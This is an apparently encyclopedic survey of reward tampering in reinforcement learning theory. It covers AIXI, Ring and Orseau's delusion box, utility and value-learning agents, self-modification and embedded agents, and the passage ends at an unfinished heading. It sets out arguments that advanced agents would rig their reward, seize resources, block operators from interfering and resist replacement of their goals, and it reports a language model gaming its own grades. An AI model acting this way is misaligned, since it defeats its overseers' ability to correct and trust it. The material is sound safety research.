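# Reward Signals Inside the Environment and the Argument That Advanced Agents Will Take Control of Them

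## Reward as a number from outside and reward as a physical process

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number called reward over time. Designers use it when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down the behaviour that produces it. They arrange for high reward to follow when the task goes well, and leave the agent to find out how to do it. The attraction, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, is that one algorithm could automate any task, because an agent that can get high reward only by doing the task must learn to do it.

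In a real installation, sensors, wires, programs and people produce the reward, and all of them are part of the environment the agent acts on. A capable enough agent might find that it can get more reward by acting on them than by doing the task. Researchers have argued since 2011 that idealised agents would do this, though the worry is older.

### A score typed into a computer

Suppose a grower puts an agent in charge of a greenhouse. The agent controls the vents, lamps and irrigation, and each setting it chooses is an action. Cameras and thermometers send it observations. Every evening the grower inspects the plants and types a score from 0 to 10 into a computer, which passes the number to the agent as that day's reward. The actions, observations and rewards so far make up the history, and the agent's policy is the rule that turns a history into the next action. Learning means finding a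 policy that gets more reward.

Designers separately choose how far ahead the agent counts reward. They can set a horizon, a last step after which rewards don't count, or they can discount, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t* for some γ below 1. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, interprets γ as the agent's chance of surviving each step and points out that any such factor introduces a time scale of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With daily scores and γ = 0.99, that is about 100 days.

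The choice of γ can change which plan an agent prefers. Suppose the present routine earns a reward of 7 a day, while overhauling the greenhouse would earn nothing for thirty days and 10 a day from then on. At γ = 0.99, the routine is worth 700 and the overhaul about 740, so the agent prefers the overhaul. At γ = 0.9, the routine is worth 70 and the overhaul about 4. An agent that discounts steeply gives little weight to rewards that require long preparation, whatever the preparation is for.

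Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, or reward signal, which the agent actually receives and maximises. The grower in the greenhouse may see only one number, and on most evenings the two rewards agree. They differ when the grower mistypes an 8 as a 3, and they would also differ if the agent found a way to enter its own scores.

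### AIXI's decision rule

Much of the theory concerns universal agents, idealised learners that consider every computable environment and plan optimally across all of them. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing the action in cycle *k* on one line. It is easier to follow in two steps, with *x* standing for an observation and its reward together, and 1:*m* for all the cycles from the first to the last:

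$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The first line gives a weight *W* to every possible course of events. Each *q* is a program that describes one possible version of the whole environment, including the greenhouse, the weather and the grower. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given *q* and the agent's actions *a*, it outputs a sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r*. The sum includes only programs whose output matches the history, and AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that get even one past reading wrong.

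Each surviving program *q* has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting, the universal prior, as a formal version of Occam's razor. In the second line, the bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*. The alternating maxima and sums in front of it are a planning method called expectimax, which averages over everything the environment might send back, picks the action with the best average, and works backwards from the end of the agent's life to the present.

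In a toy example, suppose only two programs remain consistent with AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, opening the vents earns 5 under either program. Closing them earns 4 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. AIXI therefore closes the vents, even though it assigns 80 per cent probability to the program under which opening them earns more. An improbable hypothesis can thus change what AIXI does if some action earns a very high reward under it.

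No computer can run this rule exactly. The sum ranges over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing their next output, and no general procedure can tell those from programs that are merely slow. A machine can compute better and better approximations to AIXI's choice but can't certify that it has found that choice, a status Hutter calls limit-computable. His bounded variant, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to length *l* with time *t* per cycle. It needs time of order *t* · 2^*l*, and for programs of 300 bits, 2^*l* alone exceeds 10^90. Much cruder approximations do run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

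AIXI is also not the best agent in every world. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which one first action leads to reward 1 for ever and the other to reward 0 for ever, with the two actions swapped between the worlds. Any first action therefore leads to reward 0 for ever in one of them. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, mentions later, more negative results showing that AIXI explores too little to become optimal in the long run and performs badly with some priors.

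Researchers still use AIXI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence, since no other agent earns more expected reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. They use it to bound superintelligence from above, complementing extrapolation from present systems, which approaches it from below. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. They also argue that training a very large model to predict text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction, but they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI and that the gap between the two remains wide.

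AIXI, an idealised agent, is useful for studying reward because its planning has no errors. If it would seize control of its own reward, the fault lies in what it maximises. Whether a trained network with limited computing power would do the same needs a separate argument.

### The agent outside the world

In AIXI's formula, rewards arrive as input from outside the agent. Hutter draws the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one carrying actions out and the other carrying observations and rewards in. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach. Reward is a stretch of symbols on the incoming tape, and nothing in the drawing represents a grower, a keyboard or a cable. Hutter made the arrangement one-sided on purpose, because humans will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

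In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. Its policy is fixed, nothing in the environment can overwrite it, and its position resembles that of a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) names this player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her surroundings, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Agents in her position are embedded. The greenhouse controller is embedded because it runs on a computer in a shed, where a leaking irrigation pipe could destroy it.

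None of the environments AIXI considers contains AIXI itself, because each of them is computable, at least in the sense that a machine can approximate it from below, and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that it follows that if the true environment contains a second AIXI, the first one does not consider that environment either.

AIXI can represent tampering with its reward, even though it cannot represent its own computation, because the machinery that produces the reward is part of the environment. Some of the programs *q* simulate the shed in detail, with the grower, the keyboard and the computer, and print as reward whatever number is in a certain memory cell. AIXI can plan with such a program as readily as with any other.

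Cohen and colleagues build their case on a hypothesis of this kind, that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If a probabilistic Turing machine can simulate the world, this hypothesis is among those AIXI considers. It is also true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and hold its reward at the maximum, AIXI will find it and carry it out. The claim that the keystroke hypothesis will come to dominate needs the most scrutiny, because a program in which reward depends on the plants themselves (a distal model) predicts nearly the same scores as one in which reward depends on the keystroke (a proximal model).

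### The links in the chain

The grower looks at the leaves, decides on a score and presses a key. A program reads the key and may rescale the score, a cable carries it, and a memory cell holds it until the agent reads it. This whole physical chain is the reward process. Everitt and colleagues describe a typical one as having an implemented reward function, usually a program, that turns information about the world into a number; sensors that supply the information; and possibly a way for the user to update the function. An agent intervenes in the provision of reward when it acts on this chain so that the number no longer depends on what it was meant to measure.

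An agent can interfere with its reward only if its actions can affect the chain that produces it. Everitt and colleagues say the problem arises when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, most clearly when it continues learning after deployment. A program that practises chess inside a simulator, while separate software keeps the score, has much less opportunity to interfere than the greenhouse controller.

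When people give the reward, they are part of the physical process too. Hutter noted in 2003 that an agent cleverer than its human teachers could raise its reward by manipulating them psychologically or threatening them, and he thought this would hold for any intelligence superior to ours. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, applies the point to his own 2001 proposal, in which an AI would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language and treat it as reward. Such an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness. He illustrates this with an agent that first earns its reward by helping a human, then performs brain surgery on the human so that the reward no longer depends on help.

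Hutter was less worried about the wiring itself. He wrote that AIXI could hack directly into its reward feedback but would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking is unlikely to improve its long-term survival. This is a reason against reckless hacking, but a much weaker one for an agent patient enough to make itself safe first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that secures its electricity and spare parts, gains enough control that its operators cannot interfere, and only then sets its reward permanently to the maximum. The paper compares the agent to a grizzly bear that performs for fish, and has no reason to keep playing the human's games once it understands where the fish come from. By the same arithmetic as in the greenhouse example, a month of unrewarded preparation can be worth it at γ = 0.99 but hardly ever is at γ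 = 0.9.

### Wireheading, tampering and gaming

The oldest name for short-cutting one's own reward, wireheading, goes back to experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains so that pressing a button stimulated what Everitt and colleagues call the pleasure centre. The rats soon became so addicted to the button that they forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors later saw similar effects in patients treated with brain electrodes. The rats are an imperfect model for the argument about machines because the experimenters installed the wire and supplied the button, while the argument concerns an agent that works out for itself how its reward is delivered. Unlike the rats, a far-sighted agent would also look after its own survival.

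Aslanides built a small software version in which an agent of the AIXI family searches a maze of square tiles for one that dispenses reward. Another tile modifies the agent so that everything it perceives afterwards is maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the modifying tile comes within those six steps, then heads straight for it. After that it does nothing useful, since every action is equally rewarding. The demonstration shows the incentive clearly, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent would discover such a tile's effect, because this agent could hardly have planned a route to the tile unless its model already included what the tile does.

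"Wireheading" is a loose term, and later authors have split it into narrower categories. Reward-function tampering means changing the program that computes reward, or the feedback that trains that program. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues observe that a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Input tampering leaves the program alone but gives it false information. If a camera that counts red tomatoes replaced the grower, an agent could fool it by putting a poster of ripe tomatoes in front of the lens. The delusion box, a thought experiment from 2011, is a general-purpose version of this trick.

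Everitt and colleagues expressly exclude gaming a badly written reward function from their definition of tampering. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If a careless designer had instead rewarded each *arrival* of a diamond, the agent could push one diamond in and out of the area repeatedly to collect more reward. The program would be intact, its information would be correct, and the reward signal would be exactly what the designer had specified, but the designer would have specified the wrong thing.

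The line is harder to draw with a human judge. If the greenhouse agent grows its best plants beside the door, where the grower always looks first, it could be described as gaming a lazy scoring method or as feeding the scorer misleading information, and both descriptions seem fair. The distinction still matters because it affects what a designer can do. After any single case of gaming, the designer can say that the specification was careless and write a better one. Cohen and colleagues argue that this response no longer works once an agent can gain enough power to intervene in the provision of its own reward, because no designer can close every loophole in the procedure that delivers it. Even if the grower scored the plants perfectly every evening, such an agent could interfere with the computer into which the grower types the scores.

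## The delusion box and agents that can rewrite their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau let a single imaginary device, the delusion box, stand for the many ways an agent could interfere with its reward, and asked which kinds of agent would use it. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau extended the question to agents that receive no reward.

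### A filter the agent can program

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment holds the plants, the weather and the grower. The delusion box sits between it and the agent, and runs a program *d* on every observation before the agent receives it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t = (d_t,\, a^e_t)$$

Here *o*^*e* is what the inner environment sends and *o* is what the agent receives. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent can then load any program, such as one that turns every score into a 10, and still open and close the vents. Nothing in the inner environment can read the program.

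The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make *P*(DB), its probability that a delusion box exists, as high as their arguments require. This is a substantial assumption, since AIXI tends to explore too little. Their arguments therefore apply only to an agent that has already found the box, and do not show whether an agent would find one.

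### Four agents

All four agents plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they count as success. The value of a history *h* is

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

The utility function *u* scores the history so far, and the horizon function *w* weights each score by how far in the future it falls. The rest of the line is expectimax planning again, with ρ denoting the agent's own probabilities.

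| Agent | Utility *u*(*h*) | Horizon *w* | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Counts the next *m* steps equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | Counts the next *m* steps equally | Yes |
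| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total weight of the environments that still fit the history | Counts only the step *m* ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-maximising agent can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 for ever. If a box exists with probability *P*, doing so is worth more than *P* per step. Leaving the box alone is worth less than *P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*), where *r̄* is the average reward for honest work and the second term assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), if not sooner. This threshold is about 0.77 if honest work earns 0.7 on average, and about 0.95 if it earns 0.95. Raising the reward for honest work can delay the switch, but only a perfect reward would rule it out.

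The goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but it uses its observations to judge whether it has reached its goal. Suppose the goal is to see forty ripe tomatoes. Growing them takes eleven steps, while the box can show a picture of them after one. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. This result depends heavily on the steep discounting of delay, and the argument would give the agent no reason to use the box if it saved no time.

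For the prediction-seeking agent, the argument relies on Hutter's result that a predictor makes roughly −log ρ(*q*) mistakes before it has learned its environment, where ρ(*q*) is the environment's prior weight. An environment with more weight therefore takes fewer mistakes to learn. Together, the environments with a delusion box have more weight than the single true one. If the weights were 2^−20 and 2^−500, the agent would need about 20 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box and about 500 to learn everything else. Once convinced, it programs the box to show something perfectly predictable and makes no more mistakes.

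The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for a picture it has programmed itself. Every environment with a delusion box would produce the same picture, so seeing it doesn't rule any of them out. To reduce ρ(*h*) further, the agent has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as designed, and suggest that it may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

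The recommendation of a knowledge-seeking agent has two problems. Aslanides tested close relatives of this agent in a maze with a tile that produced random observations next to the starting point. Two, which value improbable observations, stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. A third, which values changes in its own beliefs, ignored the tile and explored normally. The agent also suits only a designer who wants knowledge, since a knowledge-seeking greenhouse controller, for example, would grow tomatoes only to learn from them.

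Of the three agents that use the box, only the reward-maximising agent can still observe the world. Reward is only one part of its observation, so it can fake that part and let the rest through. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The other two agents have to replace their observations, so they lose their information about the world.

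### Which steps are proved

Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", keeping the words "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The algebra behind the reward-maximising agent's threshold is sound if the two bounds hold. The high value of *P*(DB) is an assumption, which Ring and Orseau support by citing a proof technique from Orseau's earlier work. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

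The reward-maximising agent's utility is the number it receives, and the box lets it choose that number, so a stricter proof would mainly settle when the agent switches to using the box. Making the agent more careful about changing itself would not help. Ring and Orseau note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own program only after proving that the change is useful, would not prevent use of the box, because using it is useful by the agent's own measure.

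### When the agent can be destroyed

In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau now put the agent at risk by placing its program in the inner environment, where events can alter it. An infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever program is there. For comparison, they add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a simple case in which the reward-maximising agent's program can be replaced only by a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The box delivers a reward of 1 while the original program is intact and 0 after it is replaced. This is the same as the survival agent's utility function, so the best possible versions of the two agents behave identically. In the greenhouse, such an agent would fix its score at 10 and spend the rest of its effort protecting the computer in the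 shed. It would tend the plants only if neglecting them put the computer at risk.

The equivalence strictly holds only in this special case and for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the limit. The result still supports the view that a wireheading agent, unlike Olds and Milner's rats, would keep protecting itself.

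The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The box becomes more attractive if the real goal is dangerous to pursue. The prediction-seeking agent must let in real observations to notice threats, but each observation risks a prediction error. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, since a simpleton learns nothing, but survival alone does not achieve its goal.

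The goal of survival also discourages curiosity. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns that environment a high enough probability, it never takes the action again, even if the danger has long since passed.

### Scoring the world instead of the input

The reward-maximising, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents all score something that the box can edit. The obvious remedy is to score the world itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference in two lines, for an agent that takes a single action *a*:

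$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r$$

$$V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

*B* stands for the agent's beliefs, *s* for the resulting state of the environment and *r* for the reward signal. An agent that follows the second line is a utility agent. Suppose that tending the plants has a 0.9 probability of producing a healthy crop and a reward of 1, and otherwise produces nothing. Rigging the signal guarantees a reward of 1, but the crop dies. The reward agent values tending at 0.9 and rigging at 1, so it rigs the signal. A utility agent that assigns 1 to a healthy crop and 0 to a dead one values tending at 0.9 and rigging at 0. Its calculation doesn't include the reward signal, so it gains nothing by changing the signal.

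Everitt and Hutter compare this to the experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine gives whoever enters it any experiences they want, and these feel exactly like real life. Nozick thought people have reason to refuse, partly because they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them. He concluded that pleasure is not all that matters to us. A reward agent would enter the machine. A utility agent would understand the machine equally well but refuse, because its calculation, unlike the reward agent's, includes what happens outside the machine.

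The comparison also casts doubt on the word "delusion". *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that reward hacking looks like a failure only when judged against some goal beyond the reward signal. A utilitarian who values only pleasure could accept both the box and the experience machine. The reward agent also need not hold any false beliefs about its crop.

### Why a utility function over observations is not enough

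In the same year as Ring and Orseau, Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is reward, which is not a human goal. He proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that the designer chooses and that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. He called these agents observation-utility maximisers.

Removing the reward does not by itself protect such an agent. If its utility function assigns high utility to any history in which the camera shows ripe tomatoes, the agent can use the delusion box to produce those images. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is an observation-utility maximiser with this weakness. But Dewey acknowledges that any agent can be written in this form, so the category must also include agents that would leave the box alone. Since the history records actions as well as observations,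 a utility function could assign no value to tomatoes that appear just after the agent has reprogrammed its own camera feed.

In the maze Aslanides built in the AIXIjs software, the self-modifying tile sets the agent's reward to about 10^16, while the ordinary dispenser gives 100. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added a version closer to the delusion box. Its tile leaves the reward rule alone and changes what the agent observes, so that the agent seems to be surrounded by reward dispensers wherever it goes. An agent that computes its reward from its observations heads for the tile. In mazes from 7 to 20 squares wide, agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

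A trained language model can end up in a similar position without such planning. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model's own grades determined its reward. The reward rose almost to its maximum of 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Training can produce this result by reinforcing whatever outputs come with high grades, so the result is weak evidence that the model understood how its reward worked.

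### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard proposed an agent that first infers a model of the environment from its history, then applies its utility function to the state of that model. He based the idea on his own experience. He cannot see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness as his mental model represents it. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

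His first worked example has three on–off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, which change by a fixed rule, except that at each step *s* takes the wrong value with probability 0.01. The agent normally observes *s* and *v*, but it can switch on a delusion box and choose what it observes instead. It scores 1 whenever it correctly names *r*, which it never sees.

During training, the agent's observations follow a repeating seven-step sequence, which two on–off variables could not generate by themselves. When the agent uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been if the agent had kept watching. The shortest explanation is that the world keeps running while the box is on. With this model, the agent can predict that using the box would make it lose track of *r* as random errors accumulate, which would worsen its guesses and lower its expected utility,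 so it leaves the box off. In a second example, Hibbard calculates that an agent that keeps watching scores 0.875 on average, against 0.5 for one that keeps the box on.

Hibbard proves that the agent in the first example will not use the box if it has learned the correct model. He argues less formally that it very probably will learn this model, and he acknowledges that two examples do not establish the result for a broad class of agents. His proof also relies on the agent's need for information. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so it has no reason to prefer either real or false observations.

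Hibbard proves that an agent would not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the replacement by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, an assumption that Ring and Orseau drop in the second half of their paper. Majha and colleagues raise the related worry that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might edit those beliefs.

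### The price of a utility function

The grower can look at the plants and type a number for a reward agent, but for a utility agent someone has to define a good greenhouse in terms the agent can apply to its own model of the world. The agent has not yet learned that model when the designer writes the utility function, so Hibbard has the designer supply specifications, such as descriptions, images or recordings, for the agent to match to structures in the model it learns. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the agent must find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

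Everitt and Hutter consider this the main drawback of utility agents. Vague aims such as making humans happy are hard to specify in any language. If the agent represents the world inside a neural network, its designers may also not know which part of the network represents the tomatoes. A utility function attached to the wrong part could lead the agent to pursue a different goal, even if it never used a delusion box.

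In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that his approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer to the worry that the model might be inaccurate, but it doesn't help a designer who has an accurate model and cannot read it.

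Dewey proposed a way to avoid writing the utility function by hand. His value learner starts with a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on the agent's history. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the pool. The designer only has to specify what counts as evidence about the right function, and in later proposals that evidence can be the reward signal. But the agent receives this evidence through its observations, and Everitt and Hutter warn that straightforward value learners may alter their own sensory input so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy. In the greenhouse, such an agent could alter its input to show a grower who is pleased with dead plants.

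## Universal agents whose own code lies in the environment

The computer in the greenhouse shed holds both the grower's scores and the program that chooses the agent's actions, so an agent that could alter the scores could probably alter the program too. Orseau and Ring examined changes to an agent's program in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, a companion to their delusion-box paper. It appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks. In the paper's model, agents based on AIXI can rewrite their own code, which the environment can read but not change.

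### The Simpleton Gambit

If an environment can read the agent's code, it can make reward depend on both the agent's program and its actions. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a dilemma they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous and fully trusted scientist offers someone an operation that will make them forever happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever they choose. The operation will also make them as intelligent as a stone, and it has a small chance of going wrong.

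The grower in the greenhouse might promise to type a 10 every evening for ever if the agent replaces its program with one that only leaves the vents half open. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out, an agent that maximises utility accepts such an offer, because nothing else is worth as much, and does very badly if it has misjudged the offer. Suppose the agent now averages 7 a day and would get nothing if the promise were false. It should accept if it thinks the probability that the promise is true is above 0.7. The agent's intelligence matters in this calculation only as a means of getting reward.

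In the gambit, a reward-maximising agent gives up its code because only the simpleton that replaces it receives the full reward. In Ring and Orseau's delusion box result, such an agent behaves like a survival agent and protects its code, because the simpleton that replaces it sets the reward to 0. In both cases the agent values its own program only for its effect on the reward it receives, which explains the apparent conflict between the results.

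Read access also undermines the usual standard of success for universal agents. Orseau and Ring (2012) note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that for any agent, there is an environment that recognises its code and gives it a reward of 0 for ever, while giving every other agent 1. Therefore, no reward-maximising agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

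### Three ways to value a rewritten goal

In the gambit, someone offers the agent a reward for changing, but an agent might also rewrite its goal without any outside offer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent submits the command depends on how its designer defined the value of an action.

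In their model, each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. They compare three definitions of value:

$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

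Here *h*′ is the history after the next step, and *V* is the value of everything that follows. The present utility function is *u*~*t*~, and *u*~*t*+1~ is the one the agent chooses for the next step. The present policy is π, and π~*t*+1~ is the policy the agent will follow after the change.

Suppose a greenhouse agent gets a utility of 0.7 for each day it tends the plants, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can keep its utility function, or it can tend the plants today and replace the function with one that always returns 1. After the change it would neglect the plants, and its original utility function assigns neglect a utility of 0.

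| Value function | Utility function used to score the future | Policy assumed to act in the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have at the time | Either | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one the change installs | 7 | 0.7 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it evaluates each future time step with the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy beats switching to a utility function that always returns 1, which achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). After the switch, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving the maximum score, though they grant that it might equally be indifferent to being switched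 off.

The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its future actions, so it is indifferent between keeping its program and damaging it. It has no incentive to change itself but may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer. Designers who think of the agent as outside its world typically build this kind.

The realistic agent foresees that its successor would neglect the plants and counts this as a loss because it still scores the future with its present utility function. The 2016 theorem about this agent strengthens Hibbard's earlier proof. Hibbard required a strict gain before the agent would change itself, and showed that some optimal policy makes no changes. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster, but its successors'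 actions will be just as good by the original utility function.

The theorem assumes that what the agent observes does not depend on the modification itself. This excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment reads the agent's code and rewards the agent for changing it. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe how hard this is for agents that approve a change only after proving something about their successors. If the agent's reasoning system is too strong, the system becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if the system is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

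Realistic valuation does not protect the reward signal. A reinforcement learner's utility function is the latest reward. A realistic chess agent would refuse to replace this function with the constant 1, because its successor would win fewer games and so receive less reward. But Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their result doesn't cover an agent that alters the chessboard program to report high reward when the agent is losing. The original utility function counts that reward in full, so the realistic agent has an incentive to make the alteration.

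Realistic valuation may even make the problem harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to replace a badly specified initial utility function. A realistic agent whose utility is the reward signal would therefore defend that goal even after its designers noticed the mistake. If the utility function is meant to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

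### When the environment computes the agent

In the models so far, the agent's code may be in the world, but its computation happens outside. Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper moves the computation into the world too, in two steps. It first defines a space-embedded agent, which proposes its own next program and receives back from the environment the program it will actually run. The grower might have upgraded the proposed program, or a leaking pipe might have corrupted it. An infinitely fast machine outside the world still runs the returned program. The paper then defines a space-time-embedded agent, for which the environment itself runs the program and determines how much computation the agent gets.

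The definition of the best such agent is short:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The initial program π~1~ has a fixed maximum length in bits. The probabilities ρ describe what the world will turn the program into at each later step, *u* scores the result, and γ~*t*~ weights each step. The formula contains no actions, observations or rewards. It has only one maximization, whereas AIXI's has one for every cycle, because the programmers choose only π~1~ and nothing else is chosen. Orseau and Ring observe that the agent's decisions after that are computations the environment performs on the bits the programmers supplied.

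The utility function is used by whoever judges the programs, and the agent doesn't need to contain a representation of it. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent is a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter the patch and destroy the heart. The best patch is the one that keeps its heart intact longest, which may require learning about its surroundings and avoiding gliders. The utility function could instead count the cells that are on in the whole grid.

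Whether the conclusion about reward survives full embedding depends on which part of the world *u* scores. If *u* is the number in the memory cell where the grower's score arrives, the conclusion survives, because the best initial program is one that gets the highest number into that cell and keeps it there. If *u* counts ripe tomatoes in the greenhouse, a program gains nothing by falsifying the score. This is the earlier contrast between reward agents and utility agents, applied here to the designer's criterion for choosing a program.

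The definition is hard to use because the designer needs both a utility function over the world and an accurate ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into ρ. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

### Death as missing probability

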